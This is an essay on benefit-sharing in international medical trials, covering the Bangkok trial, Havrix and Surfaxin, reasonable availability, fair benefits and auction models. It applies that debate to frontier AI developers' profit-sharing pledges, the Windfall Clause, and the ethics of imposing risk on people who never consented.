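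Defenders of the placebo said that the women who took it would have had no treatment outside the trial either. Critics answered that no ethics committee would have allowed such a trial in the United States, and that the researchers had no plan to supply the drug in the host countries if it worked. The CDC and Thailand's Ministry of Public Health ran the Bangkok trial, so private profit was not the main motive. Women who couldn't get the long course had the most to gain from a short one. But if the short course was still too expensive for the host countries, most of the savings would go to rich countries.

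In the second trial, which began in Thailand in 1991, the US Army and the Thai health ministry tested Havrix, a vaccine against hepatitis A. It involved 40,119 children at 148 primary schools, according to *Protection against hepatitis A by an inactivated vaccine* (1994). About half received Havrix and the others received a hepatitis B vaccine, so both groups got a useful vaccine. Havrix was 94% effective, and about 31,000 of the children later received the vaccine they had missed.

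Even so, foreigners had more use for Havrix than most Thais did. Where hepatitis A is common, people usually catch it as children, when it is mild, and are then immune. Adults from richer countries are more likely to become seriously ill. American forces had more than 180,000 cases of infectious hepatitis in the Second World War, according to the US military's information paper *Hepatitis A Vaccine*. *Havrix® Waging War Against a Common Enemy* (2002), a case study by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes soldiers and travellers as the vaccine's main users. The manufacturer, SmithKline Beecham, gained from selling it to them. But Thailand might have come to need the vaccine more as its sanitation improved, because children who escape the infection can catch it as adults.

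The third trial never took place as planned. Discovery Laboratories, an American company, had developed Surfaxin, a synthetic version of the substance that allows a baby's lungs to take in oxygen. US regulators had already approved four such products, called surfactants, for premature babies with respiratory distress. In 2001, the company planned to test Surfaxin in Latin American hospitals that had none of the four, and to give 325 babies a placebo. In Europe, it planned to compare Surfaxin with an existing surfactant.

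The consumer group Public Citizen estimated the cost in lives in its *Letter Requesting that HHS Halt Plans for Unethical Placebo-Controlled Study* (2001). It assumed that 30% of the babies would die without a surfactant, that half of those deaths would be due to respiratory distress, and that a surfactant would prevent 34% of them:

325 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.34 ≈ 17 preventable deaths

In return, the company offered to modernise the hospitals' intensive care units, train staff and supply Surfaxin at a reduced price. Its chief executive later promised to sell the drug at a very low price throughout the host countries for ten years. The company's main market was in rich countries, and it would profit from reaching that market sooner.

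Even the babies on placebo might have been better off than with no trial, because of the improved intensive care. By Public Citizen's figures, the trial would have saved about 17 lives in a second group of 325 babies if they had received Surfaxin and it had worked as well as existing products. But a trial that gave every baby a surfactant would have saved about 33 lives, so the company, like the skipper who owned the boat, could have offered better terms.

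The trial was redesigned in April 2001. Public Citizen's *Placebo-Controlled Drug Trial in Latin America Redesigned* (2001) announced that every baby would receive active treatment. Huggett, a trade journalist, reported that the new trial would enrol about 1,500 babies, most likely in North America, South America and Europe. Any hospital that lost its place in the trial would also have lost the better intensive care, a kind of loss that worries defenders of such trials.

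### The case for reasonable availability

Reasonable availability is the rule that if a treatment succeeds in a trial, the sponsors must make it available to the population that hosted the trial. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which publishes international research guidelines, first emphasised the rule in 1993. Its 2002 guidelines paired the rule with a second requirement, responsiveness, under which research must address the host community's health needs and priorities.

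*Fair Benefits and Its Critics* (Wendler and Shah, 2017) explains why ethicists wanted both rules. Responsiveness gives sponsors a reason other than poverty and easy recruitment for choosing a community. Availability is meant to ensure that the people who bear the risks share in the results. The legal scholar George Annas and the physician Michael Grodin argued that without a commitment to availability, rich countries were exploiting poor ones to get knowledge quickly for their own use.

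The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Responsiveness to Host Community Health Needs* (2008) that the two rules work best together. A poor community may have many people with prostate cancer, but a new treatment for it may not be a priority if malaria kills more people at a younger age. Similarly, hospitals that couldn't get any of the four existing surfactants had little reason to want Surfaxin as a fifth, especially since it had no features that made it more suitable for them. On a looser reading of responsiveness, the better intensive care units could still have justified the trial.

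If sponsors have to test drugs that the host community urgently needs, and to supply the drugs they test, they have a reason to develop drugs that are useful to poor countries. London notes that diseases mainly affecting developing countries caused about 90% of the world's burden of premature death but attracted only about 10% of research spending. Compensating host communities in some other way would not change this imbalance.

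### From the type of benefit to the amount

In March 2001, the bioethics department at the NIH Clinical Center organised a workshop in Malawi, where the philosopher Reidar Lie argued that ethics committees should not require a guaranteed supply of the product for approval. The participants developed this idea in two papers, *Fair Benefits for Research in Developing Countries* (2002) and *Moral Standards for Research in Developing Countries* (2004). The second paper calls the older rule "sometimes too stringent, and sometimes too lenient".

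They followed Wertheimer in holding that exploitation depends on how much people receive, not on what they receive. A company could supply a drug to the host community and still keep far too much of the gain. The older rule would also forbid a trial that offered clean water or a new clinic instead of the drug, even if the community preferred it.

The older rule also gives people little or nothing when a trial produces no successful treatment. Early safety trials aren't designed to show that a drug works, and many later trials find that it doesn't. Wendler and Shah think that most trials may well fail or go unfinished. Observational studies, such as the one Lavery and colleagues (2010) discuss in *'Relief of oppression'*, don't test a product. Participants still bear risks in all of these studies.

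The fair benefits framework keeps responsiveness but replaces reasonable availability with three principles:

- Participants and their community should receive a fair level of benefits. The level rises with the risks and burdens they bear, and with how much other people gain from their contribution.
- People in the host community should help to decide what the benefits will be.
- A trusted body, such as the World Health Organization, should keep a public record of earlier agreements, so that communities can compare a new offer with deals already accepted as fair.

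Some critics think the benefits should at least be related to health or to the study. Wendler and Shah reply that clinics pay research nurses in money, and that nobody expects a shoe factory to pay its workers in shoes. This is a good argument that fairness doesn't require a particular type of benefit. But without such a requirement, sponsors have less incentive to develop drugs that poor countries need, and responsiveness is harder to explain. Wendler and Shah leave open why the drug must treat a local disease if the sponsor can pay for a school and take the drug home.

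### How communities could bid each other down

London and Zollman (2010), in *Research at the Auction Block*, argue that negotiations under the fair benefits framework would leave host communities with very little. The supplement to their article treats these negotiations as an auction. They assume that at least two communities could host any given trial, and that the sponsor will choose the cheapest. The sponsor need not be greedy, since a public agency with a fixed budget also wants to pay for as many trials as possible.

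Suppose a trial is worth 100 units to the sponsor, and hosting it would cost three communities 10, 14 and 20 units. A community that isn't chosen gets nothing, so each would accept any payment above its cost. They undercut each other until the community with a cost of 14 drops out. The winner receives about 14 units and so gains about 4, while the sponsor gains about 86.

Changing the form of the auction wouldn't help. If the communities submitted sealed bids, each would ask for more than its cost, but not so much that a rival was likely to ask for less. The revenue equivalence theorem implies that, under London and Zollman's assumptions, the sponsor would still keep, on average, the whole value of the trial minus the second-lowest cost.

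More competition makes the host's share even smaller. The table shows the average results if each community's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 30 units. The numbers are invented, but the calculation follows the theorem.

| Communities competing | Payment to the host | Host's gain after costs | Sponsor keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.3 | 6.7 | 76.7 |
| 4 | 18 | 4 | 82 |
| 9 | 14 | 2 | 86 |
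| 19 | 12 | 1 | 88 |

The model assumes that everyone knows the value of the trial, the number of bidders and the likely range of costs. London and Zollman admit that this is a strong assumption, but point out that the framework's public record is meant to spread this kind of information. The record might also speed up the bidding, because a community could look up the last agreement and offer to accept slightly less.

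London and Zollman also consider a much stricter rule, under which a sponsor must choose one community before negotiating and abandon the trial if the talks fail. An equal division is then possible, since neither side could do better by changing only its own demand. But if one community gets half the value of a trial, another can offer to host the next one for 40%, and both it and the sponsor will be better off. London and Zollman expect communities to foresee this and ask for little from the start.

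Wendler and Shah reply that the critics have misunderstood the framework. The 2002 paper did say that the host community should "determine" whether the benefits are fair, but Wendler and Shah compare this to a jury determining whether a defendant is guilty, and a community can be wrong just as a jury can. Defenders of the framework have also said that a desperate community might give informed consent to an exploitative trial, and that the public record is meant to provide an outside check.

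This shows that the framework doesn't define a fair deal as whatever the parties agree to. The deals may still be unfair, because a community that knows an offer is too low may accept it to avoid losing the trial. If the record includes many such deals, the next low offer will also look normal. The record would be a better check if someone had the power to exclude unfair agreements and block trials that offered less.

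*Against Permitted Exploitation in Developing World Research Agreements* (Wenner, 2014) compares such a limit to a minimum wage. A community that demands more on its own will lose the trial, but if all communities have to demand more, none can undercut the others. In the example, a minimum payment of 30 units would still leave the sponsor with 70, while a community with costs of 12 would gain 18 instead of 2. A minimum in only one country would probably drive trials elsewhere. Wenner suggests that American and European regulators could enforce a minimum across more countries by making access to their markets depend on compliance.

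### What level of benefit is fair?

The bioethicist Angela Ballantyne objected that the framework has no independent standard for how high the minimum should be. If the parties decide case by case what is fair, the only deals anyone can object to are those that the weaker side didn't knowingly accept. A debate about exploitation then turns into one about consent, although the framework's defenders accept that people can consent to exploitation.

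Ballantyne's alternative is a maximin principle, under which the best arrangement is the one that makes the worst-off side as well off as possible. Host communities are usually much poorer than sponsors, so under this principle they should receive as much as possible while the research remains worthwhile. Ballantyne suggested a global tax on international research to pay for this. The tax would also avoid the auction problem, because communities couldn't undercut each other by offering to waive it.

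The principle would set the tax below the highest possible level, because a tax that high would stop most trials. Imagine ten trials worth 10, 20, 30 and so on, up to 100 units, to their sponsors. A tax of 100 units per trial would stop all but one and raise 100 units. A tax of 50 would allow six to go ahead and raise 300. If the host communities also benefit from the research itself, the best tax is lower still, because a lower tax would allow more trials.

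Maximin is a clearer standard than "a fair level", but it would require a rich company to give up most of its gain, even if the trial involved almost no risk and regardless of how much each side contributed. It may be a better principle for distributing wealth between rich and poor than for setting the price of a particular service.

Wendler and Shah accept that the framework has no complete theory of fairness, but say that its rivals don't have one either. Nobody has shown that supplying a successful drug is enough to make a trial fair. They also point out that ethics committees have to judge whether consent is voluntary without an exact test, and nobody proposes dropping the consent requirement for that reason.

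The bioethicist Joseph Millum raised a more practical objection: ethics committees already judge whether a study's value justifies its risks, but they may know little about the value of a school or a clinic. Wendler and Shah reply that the value of a malaria vaccine trial is harder to estimate than the value of clean water, because a committee has to consider whether the approach will work, whether it will lead to a safe vaccine, and whether local people will be able to afford it. Their answer is convincing about the host's benefits, but to assess fairness a committee also has to estimate what the sponsor will gain, and Wendler and Shah acknowledge that committees don't usually do this.

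### Past injustice and the purpose of research

Other critics object that the framework looks only at the trial. Many host communities are poor partly because richer countries have treated them unjustly, and their poverty can make trials there cheaper. They argue that sponsors should help to correct the injustice they benefit from.

Wendler and Shah answer that sponsors may well have such duties, but that these are separate from the duty to run a fair trial. Suppose a sponsor tests a life-saving drug in two poor countries and then supplies it free to everyone there who can't afford it. People in other poor countries get nothing, although they may have suffered just as much injustice. If the sponsor has a general duty to help, donating to a charity might be a better way to fulfil it.

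The two duties are harder to separate when injustice affects what a community will accept in return for risk. A community with a good clinic wouldn't accept much risk in return for basic medical care, but one without a clinic might. If the lack of a clinic is due to injustice, a sponsor that provides only the minimum the community will accept is profiting from that injustice within the trial itself. The framework can deal with this only if its standard for a fair level of benefits doesn't depend on what the community would accept.

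Lie, whose talk had led to the framework, later agreed with many of the criticisms. In *The Fair Benefits Approach Revisited* (2010), Lie still holds that sponsors need not guarantee supply of the product, and that the Havrix trial could be justified if it was the best available way to build up facilities that Thailand needed. But Lie thinks it is a mistake to judge research by whether the exchange is fair, as we would a plumber's bill. Research is meant to produce useful knowledge, and a trial that shares its benefits fairly may still waste money that could have done more to reduce disease.

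Wendler and Shah suggest that a country could first reject trials that make poor use of resources and then apply the framework to the rest. This would address much of Lie's concern, but the framework would then be used to judge only whether a trial is fair to its hosts, which is not enough to decide whether the trial should go ahead.

Wendler and Shah conclude that these problems are reasons to refine the framework rather than reject it. They think the biggest gap is the lack of a procedure. For example, it isn't clear what an ethics committee should do if a community insists on accepting too little, or whether a sponsor may take a rejected offer to another committee. Their case against going back to reasonable availability alone is strong, since that rule gives people so little when a trial fails. But if London and Zollman are right about competition, the framework needs a procedure from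 the start, because sponsors would rarely provide the fair level of benefits without one.

### What the guidelines now require

CIOMS kept the reasonable availability rule when it revised its guidelines in 2016. In the passage Wendler and Shah quote, sponsors and researchers must "make every effort" to make a successful product available to the host population "as soon as possible". They should also help build local research capacity and involve the community in planning how to supply the product. In some cases, they should provide further benefits, such as investment in local health services, to make the overall distribution fair. CIOMS thus added part of the fair benefits approach to reasonable availability.

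The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, revised in October 2024, allows research with particularly vulnerable communities only if it responds to their health needs and priorities and they stand to benefit from the results. Researchers must also show that they couldn't do the work with a less vulnerable group, or that leaving the community out would worsen its disadvantages. Before a trial begins, sponsors and researchers must arrange continued treatment for participants who will still need it if it proves beneficial, unless an ethics committee approves an exception. This duty doesn't extend to other people in the host country.

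The rules also restrict placebos. If a proven treatment exists, researchers may use a placebo only for compelling scientific reasons, and only if doing so adds no risk of serious or irreversible harm. The original Surfaxin plan would fail this test, because babies on placebo would have been more likely to die. The Bangkok trial would probably fail as well, since HIV infection is irreversible. Its defenders could argue that the long course didn't count as a proven treatment because Thai women couldn't get it, but Public Citizen reports that the World Medical Association rejected a draft based on that argument before its 2000 revision.

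Neither document specifies what share of the gain a host community should receive. CIOMS asks for a fair overall distribution but gives no method for calculating one. A sponsor could therefore supply a successful drug cheaply, continue to treat the participants, and still keep almost all the profit from selling the drug elsewhere.

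## What the medical debate implies for frontier AI

Both rules for medical research have a counterpart for frontier AI. Reasonable availability would require that people exposed to a system's risks be able to use what it yields. Fair benefits would require that they receive a fair amount of benefit in some form, such as money, services, or public capacity like trained staff and better hospitals.

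### Access without benefit, and benefit without access

Imagine two fishing islands that face the same risk from AI. The developer gives everyone on the first island a free account with its best model, but the island has no internet connection. It gives everyone on the second island $200 but doesn't offer its products there.

The free accounts satisfy reasonable availability only if "available" means "on offer". That reading defeats the purpose of the rule, since a drug on offer in the host country doesn't help people there if none of them can afford it. Many people are in the first island's position, since two billion have no internet access, according to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh.

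| | Reasonable availability | Fair benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Free accounts, no internet | Fails | Fails |
| $200, no access | Fails | Passes if $200 is enough for the risk |
| Useful access, but the developer keeps nearly all the gain | Passes | May fail |

The fair benefits approach seems to give better answers, but money can't always replace access. If the model led to a cure for a disease common on the second island, and the developer kept the cure off the market there, $200 would be a poor substitute. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also point out that mobile phones have improved education and health in low-income countries without the conditions that donors attach to aid. That is a stronger argument against aid programmes than against cash paid directly to people.

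Reasonable availability is also harder to apply to AI than to drugs. A trial tests one product, so it is clear what the sponsor has to supply. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and other companies will own many of the resulting products. A developer can promise access to its model, but not to a drug that someone else discovers with it. Bostrom's argument for large gains depends on such medical advances.

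Wide access to a model can add to the risk. A drug has passed its safety tests by the time trial sponsors have to supply it, but releasing a model that could help people build weapons would further endanger people already exposed to AI risk. The model's developer could still provide fair benefits in another form.

### The Windfall Clause

A developer could promise people part of its future profits instead of access. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI firms commit, before any of them has a serious prospect of earning extremely large profits, to donating a share of any such profits. The share would rise with the firm's annual profit as a percentage of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

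| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of profit in this band that the firm donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The bands work like those of an income tax. In the paper's example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion:

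$24.12 billion + $464 billion = $488.12 billion

That is a little under 10% of the firm's profit.

The thresholds are very high. If gross world product is about $120 trillion today, a firm would start to pay only once its annual profit passed $120 billion. If Anthropic made the $150 billion annual profit that its valuation might imply, it would donate $300 million, or 0.2% of that profit. One reason for this caution was that firms that signed would have to compete with firms that didn't.

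The promise is also cheap to make, because a windfall is unlikely. For a firm with a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the expected cost at about $650 million in present value, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. This makes the clause easier to justify to shareholders, but that expected cost comes to only about 8 cents for each person alive.

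The clause guarantees nobody access, so it doesn't satisfy reasonable availability. It fits fair benefits better, but the payment depends on profit, not risk. A developer that exposed everyone to serious danger and then failed commercially would owe nothing, just as a drug company owes nothing under reasonable availability if its drug doesn't work. O'Keefe and colleagues mentioned that humanity would have borne the risk, but they were mainly concerned with unemployment and inequality, and a share of the profits is a more natural remedy for those.

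They also worried that firms would use accounting tricks to avoid paying. The Tax Observatory's *When Extractive Profits End up in Tax Havens* (2026) reports that oil and mining multinationals declare about 12 cents of each dollar of profit in low-tax countries, but about 20 cents of each additional dollar during a commodity boom. Moving profits abroad wouldn't help a firm avoid paying under a clause that counted its worldwide profit, though the firm might find other ways to make that profit look smaller.

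### What developers have promised so far

By late 2026, the largest commitments were in shares. Anthropic had put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's final prospectus. At the offer price of $83, those shares were worth about $70 billion. The board may, but need not, add up to 2% more each time the share price rises by 50% and stays at that level for most of 120 trading days. Three such rises would take the price to about $280 and allow the board to add at most 6%.

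Anthropic says about 20% of its shares will go to the public good. That figure includes the co-founders' revocable pledges to give away 80% of their holdings and a scheme that matches employees' donations.

The fund doesn't promise access to AI. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions possible donations to nonprofits and payments to "specific populations", and names disruption to workers' lives as one problem the fund could address. The company separately offers discounts to nonprofits and scientific institutions. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Corps programme gives at least 400 organisations a $10,000 grant, free credits to use its model Claude, and fellows whom the company pays. Adding money and staff is a good way to make access useful, but 400 such grants total only $4 million.

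It is hard to say whether $70 billion is a fair amount. Because everyone is exposed to the risk, even a fund this large would come to only about $8.50 each if it were divided among everyone alive. At the earlier rate of $10 for every one-in-a-million chance of death, that would compensate each person for a risk of about 1 in 1.2 million. If only the poorest tenth of the world's people shared the fund, they would get about $85 each. These figures don't prove that the amount is unfair, because Anthropic didn't set up the fund to compensate people for risk, and AI may benefit them in other ways.

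Fair benefits also requires that recipients have a say and that the terms be public. Anthropic's board controls the fund's payments for now and will later hand control to four managers. Three are co-founders of the company, and the fourth, Neil Buddy Shah, chairs the trust that elects some of its directors. People exposed to AI risk have no part in choosing them. Anthropic chose to use a limited-liability company, which has to disclose less than a charity, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) note in *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*. Anthropic has promised more details, but so far it has only moved shares into a wholly owned subsidiary, which doesn't yet benefit anyone outside the company.

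The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has more money on paper, but people benefit only from what it gives away. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.025% of the value of its holdings at the end of that year. A 5% payout, the yearly minimum that Pollard and Grantham-Philips report for foundations, would be over $8 billion. OpenAI restructured only in 2025, and the foundation has since made a $1 billion commitment, so its 2025 grants may be a poor guide to its later giving.

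Other plans are for Americans only. OpenAI has reportedly proposed giving the US government a stake of 1–5% for a fund that would pay citizens, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Elon Musk has promised every child in America a share in SpaceX, which also develops AI, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). A child in Lagos may bear the same risk of catastrophe and would get nothing. One aim of sharing AI profits, according to *Democratising AI* (2023), is to avoid widening the divide between leading and lagging AI nations, but a fund for Americans alone could widen it.

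Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies may be seeking insurance against regulation. A selfish motive doesn't make a benefit unfair. But if the gift persuaded a government to relax its safety rules, the people exposed to AI risk would be receiving the gift in exchange for bearing more risk.

Shares in an AI developer would also protect people better against unemployment than against disaster. If AI succeeds and puts many people out of work, the shares will probably be valuable when those people need help. After an AI disaster, they might be almost worthless. A fund that held other assets, or paid people in advance, would depend less on the developer's success, much as the clinics and clean water provided as fair benefits can help a community even when a trial fails.

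### Where the analogy with trials is weak

Trials have identified participants, individual consent, ethics review and a host community that can refuse. Frontier AI has at best partial substitutes for these.

A trial's sponsor knows who the participants are and roughly what they risk. A developer knows its customers, but if a catastrophe could reach anyone, the "host population" is the whole world. This weakens the argument that a developer owes one community something special in return for that community's service. It also weakens the complaint that developers pick people to bear the risk because they are poor, as trial sponsors may do, since people can be exposed to a global risk without being picked. The analogy is closer for local harms, such as a data centre's noise and water use, because the people affected are easy to identify.

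People exposed to AI risk have not individually consented to it, which weakens any argument that a developer may impose the risk because it shares the benefits. Both medical rules concern what sponsors owe people who have agreed to take part. Nobody thinks that giving a village a clinic would entitle researchers to inject the villagers without asking them.

Ethics committees can reject a trial that is too dangerous, or that the researchers could make safer, whatever benefits the sponsor offers. Governments and outside specialists test some AI models, but no independent committee has to approve a frontier AI project on these grounds. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that the leading companies are instead creating a self-governing structure. Wendler and Shah could defend a vague standard of fairness by relying on the judgement of ethics committees.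 That defence is much weaker if the company that pays for the benefits also judges whether they are fair.

Anthropic has a partial substitute for an ethics committee. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests with its public purpose and the interests of people "materially affected by our conduct". People exposed to AI risk surely belong to that last group. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, is meant to help keep the balance. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors. Other stockholders elect another three, and the founders hold a majority of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the agreement of a committee that the founders are likely to control.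 Unlike an ethics committee, which can stop a trial, the trust can only try to replace directors.

Sharing benefits in the form of stock could also make oversight less independent. Shah, the trust's chair, will help manage a fund that has more to give away when Anthropic's share price rises. The money isn't Shah's, but a safety decision that lowered the share price would also shrink the fund. A government that held OpenAI shares for its citizens would have the same conflict of interest when it wrote safety rules.

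Finally, a health ministry can protect its people from the risks of a trial by refusing to host it. If a country bans a developer's AI products, it loses their benefits but still bears much of the risk, because it can't keep out an engineered pandemic that began elsewhere. Sponsors have to listen to host communities partly because those communities can refuse a trial, but a developer that would lose nothing from a country's refusal doesn't have that reason to listen.

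### Countries competing for AI investment

Some countries do have something to offer developers, such as land and electricity for data centres. London and Zollman's auction argument suggests that these countries could bid each other down. A shared risk would make this worse, because countries that lost the bidding would still be exposed to it.

Suppose an AI project creates an expected loss of 10 units for each of three countries, wherever the developer builds it. Hosting the project would also cost them 4, 6 and 9 units in local resources. If only the host bore the risk, as in a medical trial, hosting would cost them 14, 16 and 19 in total, and competition to host would push the developer's payment down to about 16. But since all three bear the risk whether or not they host, they have no reason to include it in their bids, and the payment falls to about 6.

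| | Payment to the host | Net result for the host | Net result for each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the host bears the risk | 16 | +2 | 0 |
| All three bear the risk | 6 | −8 | −10 |

These invented figures illustrate how competition removes any payment for the risk. They leave out what the countries gain from using AI, which might be worth more than 10 units.

How far this happens will depend on how easily developers can go elsewhere. Multinationals' effective tax rates have generally declined, but Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler (2025) found that they did not fall in the same way in oil, gas and mining, where governments also charge royalties and other levies on production. A copper mine must be where the copper is, but a developer can choose among many sites for a data centre. Customers are harder to move, so a country with many of them could demand a share of the benefits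 in return for market access, much as Wenner suggested for drugs. A poor country with few paying customers would have much less bargaining power, even if its people bore the same risk.

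## Risks imposed on people who never agreed

Most people exposed to AI risk are never offered a deal, unlike a country that bids for a data centre. The fair market price, Nash's solution and the fair benefits framework all start with two sides who could reach an agreement, so it isn't obvious that they apply to people who never made one.

### Who has agreed to what

Some of the exposed are users who have accepted a developer's terms of service. Others benefit without having agreed to anything, such as a patient whose doctor uses AI to choose a treatment. Still others bear the risk and get nothing, like the fisherman with no internet connection. (People not yet born can't agree to anything either.)

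Users come closest to having made a deal, but their agreement covers less than it seems to. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, a paper on consent to the use of personal data, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) describe a voice actor who lets a company use recordings for audiobooks. The resulting model could then imitate the actor endorsing politicians or giving financial advice. They call this the scope problem, because nobody can give informed consent to uses they can't foresee. There is also a problem of time, because if the actor withdraws consent, the recordings will go on influencing the model unless the company retrains it, and perhaps even then.

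Consent to catastrophic risk has the same problems. Someone who signs up for help with spreadsheets probably hasn't thought about engineered pandemics, and neither refusing the terms nor closing the account would protect them from one. People who will face a danger whatever they do may as well take the benefits that come with it, so using a chatbot doesn't show that they accept the danger. Users also can't consent for anyone else, including the fisherman, even if a billion of them accept a developer's terms.

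The patient is in a different position. If AI has improved their treatment, they may have good reason to welcome the risk. But this shows only that they might have agreed if someone had asked.

### Can there be exploitation without a deal?

In the usual examples, someone in a weak position accepts the exploiter's offer. The trader asks $1,000 for water because the hiker is desperate. A developer asks the fisherman for nothing, so there is no price that could be unfair.

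It is also doubtful that the developer gains from the fisherman's weakness. Berkey argues in *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation?* that exploiters typically obtain benefits they couldn't have had without the opportunity to exploit. The trader would not have made $1,000 without meeting someone in the desert, but the developer would have earned just as much if the fisherman had never been born. The fisherman's complaint then looks more like a pedestrian's complaint against someone who drops a brick from a high building without checking who is below, which is reckless whether or not anyone makes money from it. The brick example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk.

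However, many accounts of exploitation don't require consent, as the cases of slavery and the secretly sold photographs showed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation, Karl Marx thought feudalism showed exploitation most clearly because serfs visibly spent part of their time working for their lord.

The argument about the fisherman's existence also makes the wrong comparison. It should compare the actual case with one in which he and everyone else exposed to the risk could refuse it, because the developer could then no longer save money by leaving them exposed. Similarly, a factory that dumps waste in a river would save the price of a filter even if nobody lived downstream. But if villagers do live there, the factory may keep that money because they can't afford to sue.

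This argument applies only to costs that the people exposed to the risk could reasonably have asked the developer to pay. If they would gladly have accepted the project as it is, the developer saved nothing because they couldn't refuse. And if one community would have used a veto to demand almost the whole surplus, the developer did not act unfairly by avoiding that demand.

### Apples and bees

The case of an unrequested service tests both sides of this argument. Suppose you are away for the autumn and your apples are about to rot. A neighbour picks them without asking, spends $100 on the work, sells them for $1,000 and leaves $200 in your letterbox. You are $200 better off than if the neighbour had done nothing, and the neighbour has made a profit of $700.

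If exploitation requires a deal, the neighbour wronged you only by entering your orchard and taking your apples without permission. But you would have less to complain about if the neighbour had left $800, even though the trespass would have been the same. The neighbour took advantage of your absence to decide the split alone, and calling this exploitation explains why the amount matters. It doesn't explain the whole complaint, because even if the neighbour had left you the entire $900 profit, you could still object that they should have asked.

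Now suppose the neighbour keeps bees. They pollinate your trees, which adds $200 to the value of your crop, and the neighbour makes $700 from the honey. You gain as much as before, and again nobody asked you. Yet hardly anyone would call this exploitation, even though some of the honey came from your blossom, because you have a right to decide who picks your apples but not which bees visit your trees. So someone who keeps most of the gain from a service you didn't request exploits you only if they also took something you were entitled to refuse.

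Finally, suppose the bees are an aggressive strain that could kill someone, and the neighbour chose them because calmer bees cost $50 more. The benefit to you of a larger crop might still outweigh the danger. Whether the neighbour has wronged you depends on whether you had a right not to face that danger, and the same question arises for AI.

### When may someone expose others to risk?

Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) starts from the idea that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, meaning a right that other considerations can override. Hansson calls deciding when they override it the "exemption problem."

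The right can't be absolute, because even driving a car puts other people at some risk. Requiring everyone's actual consent would create "a society of stalemates", in which anyone could veto someone else's car or coal fire. It is also hard to justify a probability below which the right disappears. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so traditional theories of rights have no minimum size of harm from which to derive a minimum probability. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, is more hopeful that an ethics based on rights can solve the problem.

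Hansson considers five rules, each of which corrects a fault in the one before.

| It is acceptable to expose someone to a risk only if... | Problem |
|---|---|
| 1. A greater benefit to anyone outweighs it | One person may bear all the risk for other people's gain |
| 2. A greater benefit to that person outweighs it | This would stop all car traffic and most technology |
| 3. Rule 2 is met, or several people face the same risk under a system that benefits that person by more than the risk | People can't exchange one kind of risk for another |
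| 4. It is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage | Some people may gain very little from the system |
| 5. Rule 4 is met, and the system is equitable | This is Hansson's proposal |

Standard risk analysis uses something like the first rule. To show what is wrong with it, Hansson imagines a gas leak in a factory. Sending in a repairman would fix the leak, but he would have a 90% chance of dying. Releasing the gas would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying, which means ten expected deaths. The first rule favours sending in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him in because that would be unfair to him.

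The third rule lets drivers expose each other to the dangers of traffic, since they all gain from being able to drive. The fourth also covers more complicated exchanges. For example, you might live near a factory that makes something you never use, while people elsewhere live near one that makes something you do use.

The fourth rule would allow a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's fifth rule therefore requires a person's exposure to a risk to be "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". The people exposed must get a fair share of the advantages, rather than just some gain. A later version, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, can also require the system to remove or compensate for social inequalities caused by disease and disability.

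The rule doesn't require anyone's actual consent, but people who create a risk must justify exposing each particular person to it. Showing that total benefits exceed total risks isn't enough. Hansson adds that a right can be overridden without being cancelled. This leaves room for further duties to the people exposed, even if the risk is acceptable.

### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Drivers expose each other to much the same danger, but the fisherman doesn't expose a developer to any comparable danger. Frontier AI should have to meet the conditions without counting the benefits of other technologies. A developer could object that the fourth and fifth rules allow exchanges across a whole society, and that technology in general, from vaccines to aircraft, has made almost everyone better off. But if all technology counts as one system, a factory could poison a river for no good reason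 and defend itself by citing the benefits of penicillin. Hansson accepts that the rule needs to be more specific, and a developer's defence depends heavily on what counts as a system.

The system must also work to the advantage of each person exposed to it, so it isn't enough for people to gain on average. In the earlier example of a launch with a 30% risk of killing everyone, old people gained years of expected life, but a young person lost four years of it. A developer would have to offer that young person some other advantage or lower the risk.

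It is hard to show that anyone gains unless there is a reliable estimate of the risk. Scientists had this problem with experiments that made flu viruses spread more easily between mammals. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of such work, describes one estimate that a laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of creating a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the experiments, calculated that with his team's precautions, this would happen once every 33 billion years.

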